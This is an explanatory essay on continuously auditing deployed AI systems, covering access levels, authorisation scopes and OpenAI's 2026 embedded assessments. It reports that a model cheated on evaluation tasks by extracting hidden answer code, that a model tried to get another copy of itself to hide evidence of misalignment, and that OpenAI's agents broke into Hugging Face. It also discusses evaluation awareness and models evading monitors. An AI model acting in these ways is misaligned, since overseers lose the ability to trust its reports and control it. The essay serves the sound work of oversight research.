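# Continuous verification of AI systems in high-risk settings: authorised audits, stress tests and patches

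## What it means to check trust in a deployed model

Continuous verification means checking an AI system repeatedly while people use it, not only once before release. A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test, and the system may have changed a month later. Continuous verification matters most where errors hurt people, as in hospitals, banks and public agencies. Much of the difficulty is getting permission, since outsiders cannot check a model they have no right to examine.

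A hospital might use a model to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department by urgency. A nurse enters each patient's complaint, age and vital signs, and a doctor starts with the patient ranked most urgent. The hospital is the *operator*, the organisation that uses the model. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An *auditor* is a person or body independent of the developer that checks claims about the model against evidence.

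Today the hospital needs to know how often the model ranks heart attack patients too low, and whether this happens more to some groups than to others. The developer needs to know how the hospital uses the model, because a tool that ranks adults well may do badly with infants. The auditor needs to know that the model being tested is the one in use on the ward. Next month they will also need to check whether the developer or the hospital has changed anything, such as the model or the intake form. A wave of influenza changes the inputs even if nobody changes the model. The developer will want to hear about errors that only nurses and doctors see, and the auditor will have to decide whether last month's finding still holds.

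Audit findings can become outdated quickly. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and ran this audit three times over 13 months. Within a year, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first round and withdrawn a third model from the access route Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

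Facchini separates *version drift*, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from *product drift*, in which it replaces or removes the model behind a name. Either way, the customer calls the same name, and nothing in the answer reveals the change. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider missed its own deadline. Every model favoured elite graduates in every round, but the number that a regulator or customer would have relied on went out of date. An audit of imaginary investments cannot show how fast triage models drift, but a hospital that calls its model by name over the internet is exposed in the same way. A hospital that ran the weights on its own machines would decide when the model changed.

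### Inspecting, stress-testing and patching

Keeping the ranking model in check requires the rights to inspect, stress-test and patch it. It is better for a contract to grant these rights separately than as a bundle, because they produce different evidence and carry different risks.

An auditor inspects a system by reading its settings, the log of past rankings, the developer's test reports and perhaps the model's weights, without changing anything. A colleague can therefore examine the same system later and compare findings. Inspection provides evidence of the system's current state and what its owners have recorded. Nobody can tell from that evidence alone how the model would rank a patient unlike any in the log.

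A *stress test* is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail under hard or hostile conditions. The auditor might enter contradictory vital signs, or two hundred arrivals in an hour, or a complaint field in which a patient has typed an instruction to put him first. A failure is strong evidence, since the auditor can show anyone the input and the bad ranking. A clean run is weaker than it looks. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed scheme for keeping evaluation records, works through an invented case in which testers try 25 times to push an over-limit refund through a customer-service agent and never succeed. With no failures in n independent attempts, the upper end of the exact 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate is

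1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 25 attempts that comes to 13.7 per cent, and for 60 attempts to 6.0 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent takes 368 clean attempts. The example sets its limit at 10 per cent, so 25 clean attempts do not settle whether the safeguard works. The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts resemble what the system will meet in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the tested settings.

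A *patch* is any change to a deployed system intended to correct a fault, from a new filter to retrained weights. Suppose the developer adds a rule that moves chest pain up the list. Other cases must then move down, so the auditor's earlier figures for stroke patients no longer describe the ranking that doctors see. Srivastava's principle is that every intervention is a new claim that needs its own evidence. The obvious first step is a *regression test*, which repeats earlier tests to see whether something that worked has broken. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) told NPR that developers test, fix and test again before they decide on a release. The same cycle continues after release, while the system is ranking real patients.

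A good reason not to let auditors patch the models they judge is that they would then be certifying their own work. Where a failure would be severe or irreversible, Srivastava requires someone outside the team that made the fix to verify it.

### A scope of authorisation for the hospital's auditor

Each right needs written limits, set out in a *scope of authorisation*: who may do what, to which model version, for how long, with what records, and who can revoke it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They ask for agreements that settle what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and when a company may widen, restrict or revoke their access. The invented sample below lets the hospital's auditor inspect and stress-test the ranking model. The developer would have to countersign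 it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Two named employees of the audit firm, each with a separate account that no colleague may use. |
| Model version | The ranking model under one stated version number, with the settings, filters and intake form in use on 1 October. Any other version needs a new authorisation. |
| Permitted actions | Read the settings, the change log and six months of past rankings without patients' names. Interview triage staff. Submit up to 5,000 invented patients to a copy that has no connection to the live queue. No changes to the model, its filters or the queue. |
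| Period | 20 working days, after which the accounts close automatically. |
| Log | Time, account, input, output and files opened, for every action. The hospital, the developer and the auditor each hold a copy that none of them can edit. |
| Revocation | The medical director may suspend access at once if patients are at risk, and owes the hospital's board written reasons within two days. Findings up to that point stand. |

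The entries follow *least privilege*, which means that each person gets only the permissions the task requires. An auditor who measures ranking errors doesn't need patients' names or access to the live queue. The auditor's account therefore has neither, so a stolen password or a mistyped command can't expose the names or disrupt the queue. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists least privilege among the safeguards that other industries already use, along with accounts that shut off automatically, separation of duties and records of who opened which file.

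Narrow limits can leave questions unanswered, as in a case described by MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so their findings do not cover it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues surface, with independent mediators to settle disputes quickly. The power to revoke deserves particular suspicion, since a company that can end an audit at will can end it just before bad news emerges. The sample therefore requires the company to give written reasons for revoking and to let earlier findings stand.

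### How deep the access goes

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With *white-box access*, an auditor can read, and sometimes alter, the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Charnock and colleagues place *grey-box access* in between. A grey-box auditor sees some internal values, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the auditor chooses.

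Suppose the ranking model labels each patient "urgent" or "routine", and the label varies from run to run. A black-box auditor has to submit the same patient's details a hundred times and count the labels to estimate the probability of each, while a grey-box auditor can read the probability directly. Repeated runs are not enough to find some faults, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that switches a model into different behaviour. There may be too many possible inputs for anyone to find the trigger by trying them all. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

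Much of what an auditor needs lies outside the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into four kinds: policies and organisation charts, internal reports and control designs, staff interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. The paper is about a company's own audit department, which reports to its board, but an outside auditor would ask for the same things. Interviews reveal things that documents miss. For example, the night nurses will know whether doctors actually confirm every ranking, as the hospital's protocol may require.

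Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, wants outsiders to see the training process as well. MINT Research sets out the three tiers of access in its proposal: tests of *checkpoints* (saved copies of a model's weights at one moment in training), review of the training data, and review of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo worries that bad behaviour may appear midway through training and no longer be visible in the final version, which is the one everybody tests.

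In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues defined three levels of model access, information and time for external evaluators, the outside teams that test new models for dangerous capabilities. They wanted to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify the details. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
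|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including to checkpoints and to versions without training to refuse harmful requests; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model, topics in and left out of its training data, the developer's assertions about its own tests, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
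| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Configuration of tools and data sources, detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients (how the output shifts as internal values change), fine-tuning towards any objective, direct tests of the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, where the decision to deploy depends on the results |

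Even AL1 gives evaluators far more access than ordinary customers get, because no customer can switch off the filters. It also allows much more time than evaluators have recently had. In 2025, outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. When they wrote, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

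The main argument for giving evaluators deeper access is that they miss fewer dangers. They also raise fewer false alarms, since they can rerun a doubtful test and see the context of a result. The drawbacks are leaks, staff time and delay. A skilled evaluator may be able to use a model's word probabilities alone to work out its size and architecture, which the developer regards as a trade secret. Notes on how to get past a filter would help an attacker who stole them. The developer's staff have to supervise the evaluators, and a long evaluation can hold up a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during a long evaluation, so the version the public gets may differ from the one tested.

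Charnock and colleagues believe that technical and legal safeguards can handle most of this. They may be right about AL2, since developers have already let some outsiders fine-tune models, adjust how a model picks words, and see word probabilities. There is little experience with AL3 to show whether they are right. More of one kind of access also does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the entire training dataset but only black-box access to the model would still find a backdoor very hard to detect.

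### What an auditor may conclude

Access is an input to an audit, but someone reading the report wants to know how far to rely on its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The costs in the table are their estimates, offered "with very high uncertainty", and the dates are those they considered possible as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor cannot rule out | Readiness and cost |
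|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably assists with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any intentional concealment | Achievable now; $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
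| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools, collusion, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, evidence from the hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

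The important difference between the levels is that auditors look for deception only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, they can catch mistakes and sloppiness but have to assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Parts of the upper levels have since been tested, including embedded assessments, in which outside assessors work inside a developer under contract, and hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the code it is running.

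An AAL-1 audit covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the company, while higher levels cover progressively more of it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company eventually, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the risk. A developer may run many variants and show the auditor the best-behaved one. Components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Someone may also change the instructions, filters or tools around a model without changing its weights, which is called *configuration drift*. The hospital would read such an audit rather than commission it, and would still have to check its own intake form and night shift.

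Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research, so their enthusiasm for auditing is unsurprising. They still require that, from AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company pays. This differs from current practice, in which evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, as the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital-rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

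### Findings that lapse

Audit reports are usually dated. Brundage and colleagues want them to state *validity conditions* too, which are the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. If one of these assumptions fails, the conclusion no longer applies. For the hospital, an auditor might report that in October, on 5,000 invented patients, the model placed 1.8 per cent of heart-attack cases outside the top tenth of the queue. The finding would apply only while the version number, filters and intake form stay the same and adults make up nine tenths of arrivals, and until 31 March at the latest. If the developer ships a new version in December, the finding lapses that day, without anyone having to prove that the new version is worse.

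Read strictly, this would void every finding at every edit. Srivastava softens it by entering each piece of evidence in a register with the exact configuration that produced it, a review date, sometimes a fixed expiry, and a list of the components it depends on and how heavily. The size of a change and the strength of the dependence then determine the response. If a finding depends critically on the changed component, the smallest kind of change requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, a minor change requires a retest, and a major change invalidates the evidence. If the dependence is peripheral, even a major change requires only a review. A new model version would therefore invalidate the hospital's error rate but might not affect a finding about whether doctors confirm the rankings at night.

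The scheme is a specification that, according to Srivastava, nobody has yet validated. He also acknowledges that it does not model the cumulative effect of small changes. Fifty tiny edits to a filter could each pass without effect but together amount to a new filter, so he advises operators to limit the total.

A harder problem is that a condition can fail without the auditor finding out. If a provider changes a model without announcing it, the conditions in the hospital's report no longer hold, but the report still looks valid. Facchini would therefore require providers to announce changes and to label every response with the version that produced it. Even if providers announce changes honestly, someone has to decide which ones are material. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on this for AI, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds.

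### How often to check, and what it costs

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. Each release, training run or serious incident triggers its own review. The model's behaviour and configuration can change daily, so they want automated monitoring that raises an alert when the system leaves its certified limits. In the hospital, this would mean a yearly review of who may overrule the model, a review after every new version or missed heart attack, and a nightly test of whether the model still ranks a set of invented patients the same way. Someone has to update those patients occasionally, or the developer may end up tuning the model to them.

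Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest and are the most expensive to renew, because the work requires scarce specialists and can delay releases. Findings about governance last longest and cost least. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, an auditor who examined a developer's newest model once a year would be behind the current release for about eight months of the year. These differences could tempt auditors to focus on governance and neglect the models.

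Checking too often can also cause problems. One practitioner whose comments appear in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) cautions against reassessment after every minor change, and Brundage and colleagues likewise tell auditors to avoid over-reacting. Permanent access also keeps accounts open, which prolongs the risk of leaks that a 20-day limit was supposed to contain. Srivastava points out that continuous assurance does not require rerunning every test continuously, but his illustrative defaults for the gravest risks are still demanding: a daily check of the signals, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of the safeguards and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. A hospital with one part-time data officer would struggle to keep that up, and under Srivastava's rules a signal that nobody has reviewed does not count as monitored.

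## Access by contract: OpenAI's embedded assessments of 2026

Auditors can renew a finding every few months only if the developer gives them access to its systems that often. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms than the promise had suggested. By early December one of the four was publicly complaining about how little it could see.

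### What outsiders could see before

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged external tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. The testers used their own methods, but they worked from outside the company and before release.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reported on its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, which lets programs send inputs to a model. METR could also read the raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its coding tool. This access was roughly AL1, the lowest of the three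 levels that Charnock and colleagues defined.

METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

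METR also found some of the model's misbehaviour reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had evidently caught it. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR worried that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might have learned to avoid the monitors rather than improved. METR wrote that testing a model before release cannot show which has happened, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

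OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

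Four companies had given METR somewhat more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast capabilities were growing. METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. Regular assessments suit continuous verification better than pre-launch tests because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public facts the public report could include.

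### The pledges and a first trial

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to host embedded evaluators. By then the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

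Charnock and several colleagues argued for such arrangements in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after Altman's pledge. They say the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which an evaluator can't observe from outside. They also think embedding is the more secure way to give deep access, because the evaluators work in an environment the developer controls. They recommend that developers start now, with assessments that cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. They want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disagreements.

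OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review from 21 July to 11 August in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that access this deep reveals real faults.

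The trial also shows how little of such work may reach the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood up to 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the summary was already three months out of date when it was published.

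According to CNA, Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared evaluators' staff working on their premises might take proprietary information to rivals.

### The terms of November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. OpenAI grouped its protocols under six headings: scoping, the on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' own statements show that the terms work quite differently in practice from one assessor to the next.

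Scoping comes first because it limits the rest of the assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may use its access only for agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

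METR chooses its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. That proposal asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most useful of the scoping clauses. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions, so OpenAI has to consider that readers will learn about each refusal.

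The on-site rules resemble those of the summer trial. Apollo's and Transluce's staff work on OpenAI's equipment, and Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests there. This makes secrets easier to protect, but it might also let OpenAI watch which files an assessor opens and guess what the assessor suspects.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first approaches its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is separate from the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of OpenAI's own governance, whereas Brundage and colleagues wanted independent mediators.

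The rules on talking to OpenAI's employees are the most complicated. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an Apollo researcher, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations.

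Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Before publishing this, Apollo must either establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs, or obtain an *attestation*, which here means OpenAI's formal confirmation that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't mention the monitor in the report.

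This rule has some merit, because engineers misremember things and a company can't easily disown a fact it has formally confirmed. But OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the facts that would embarrass it most. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station's reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

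OpenAI's protocols for conflicts of interest provide for disclosures and cooling-off periods, which generally stop people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. OpenAI also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who will work on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has to know who is in its building, but it could also use the power to approve assessors to exclude those it finds difficult.

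The publication terms are better than those of the summer. Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", in Apollo's words. Apollo may explain how any redactions weaken its case, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has editorial control over its report and may also say that redactions mattered, and the board committee will receive an unredacted copy. However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

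| Assessor | Task | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, records of training attempts with their rewards, monitors and flagged behaviour | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence |
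| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed; a second assessment of the monitors, agreed provisionally | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general offer of discussions with responsible staff, where the evaluation needs them | OpenAI's general promise that assessors may publish findings |
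| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | A point of contact at OpenAI; the published terms mention no interviews | Its own report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
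| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing the inside of models | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo and Transluce have published enough detail for a reader to judge how far to trust a clean report from them. Goodfire has published the least. The agreements cover inspection and, to varying degrees, testing, but none of the published terms lets an assessor confirm that OpenAI has repaired a fault, the step that was missing in the summer. Six weeks or four months also does not amount to the continuous assessment that Charnock and colleagues recommend, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader exercise in early 2027.

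### What it would take to establish Apollo's four claims

OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess four claims: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests and red teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo defines *subversion* as a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what Apollo will receive for the first stage. The list includes training checkpoints, flagged behaviours and records of how OpenAI intervened in training.

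To judge what training rewarded, Apollo needs the training tasks, the rules for scoring them, and the *rollouts*, which are records of the model's attempts, with the reward each one earned. It can then look for cases in which a deceptive attempt scored better than an honest one, and test whether later checkpoints deceive more than earlier ones. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI gives grounds for suspicion, because it found that as *reinforcement learning* (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

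A clean sample of rollouts would not rule out rare subversion. Apollo would need about 3.7 million clean rollouts to show that fewer than one in a million contains subversion, by the same formula that gave 368 clean attempts for a failure rate below 1 per cent. Six people can't read that many, so they would have to trust software to recognise subversion. The sample would also leave rewards given in other stages of training unexamined.

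The claim about tests is complicated by *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI have shown that this awareness affects models' behaviour, and METR saw substantial signs of it in GPT-5.6 Sol. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence if the model knew it was being tested. Apollo would need the raw chains of thought, to see whether the model mentions being tested, and enough control over the scenarios to compare realistic versions with obviously artificial ones. It would also need the results of OpenAI's unpublished tests.

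For internal use, the natural evidence is the log of what OpenAI's agents did and what the monitors flagged. Flagged cases alone are not enough, because METR and Redwood had just shown that the monitors could miss things. Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged activity and the share of activity the monitors cover.

It would also need a precise claim. OpenAI told METR about attempts to conceal evidence. These look very much like subversion, so the claim that no model has ever attempted subversion may already be false. A narrower claim about particular models in particular months could still be true, and readers should check which claim Apollo ends up assessing.

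Apollo cannot settle the last claim by observation, since undetected subversion leaves no entry in the records. It would have to plant examples, such as transcripts with subversive reasoning or a model deliberately trained to scheme, and count how many the monitors catch. It would also need to know whether OpenAI had ever penalised a model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, because a model trained that way may learn to keep its intentions out of the text. METR credited OpenAI with not doing this to GPT-5.6 Sol. If subversive reasoning can go unnoticed, clean tests and logs are much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

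### The dispute of early December

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its assessors the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training. TechCrunch reported the exchange, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account.

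Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access that the company planned to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still going on. According to Chen, the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and Apollo can ask for more. He confirmed that he meant the company's largest reinforcement learning run by computing power.

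Both men may be describing the same thing. A reinforcement learning run, however large, is one part of a model's training. The run Chen offered also sounds like the one OpenAI's announcement had set aside for METR, while the announcement promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints. Data from a single run would help assess the claim about training incentives, at least for that run, but it could hardly show what other models did while OpenAI's staff were using them.

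Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In a memo, Nightingale called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be an honest result, and Apollo could explain why, because it has the right to describe its limits, but the public would still know little more about OpenAI's models than before.

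Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right. Neither Apollo nor OpenAI has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. METR, Transluce and Goodfire either declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not reply. As of 5 December the talks were continuing, and nobody had set a date for Apollo's final report. A public list of requests and answers, which Transluce has promised for its own assessment, would have quickly settled the factual part of the dispute.

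The evidence is clearer on the broader question of whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, is pleased that the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he too concludes that the terms fall short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI says this is a first phase and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

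### Who pays the assessors

Anthropic, by contrast, chose a consulting company, Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

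A large consultancy can survive the loss of one audit client more easily than a small specialist. But if Accenture publishes something damaging about Anthropic, it risks losing their joint business as well as the audit fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would clearly not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

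Transluce has gone further than the letter asks. Neither the organisation nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is not entirely at arm's length from a company that considered buying it and might make another offer.

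Refusing payment does not make an assessor fully independent, because access is valuable too. Transluce hopes for a larger assessment in 2027, which OpenAI will have to agree to. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided for this sort of reason, with no uniform rules to protect the weaker party. Meinke's complaint is some evidence that an assessor will criticise its host while asking for more access. It is hard to say whether others would do the same, because outsiders cannot tell when an assessor has kept quiet to protect its access.

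### Which restrictions have a good reason

Security is the most serious reason for restricting assessors, because information could leak to attackers and rivals. METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. These concerns explain the use of vetting, escorts and company devices, and the redaction of technical detail.

The same concerns do much less to justify a narrow scope. If assessors read an extra set of logs on an OpenAI device in an OpenAI office, those logs are much less likely to leak than if they left the building. Assessors can still remember a good idea and take it to their next job, but cooling-off periods address that risk more directly than hiding the logs does.

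OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, which is broadly true. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), observes that disclosure norms vary between evaluators because their positions and interests vary. But drafts exist. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and METR published its proposals a month before OpenAI announced the agreements. The absence of a settled standard is a fair reason to begin with a small pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should have the last word on which facts from employees an assessor may report.

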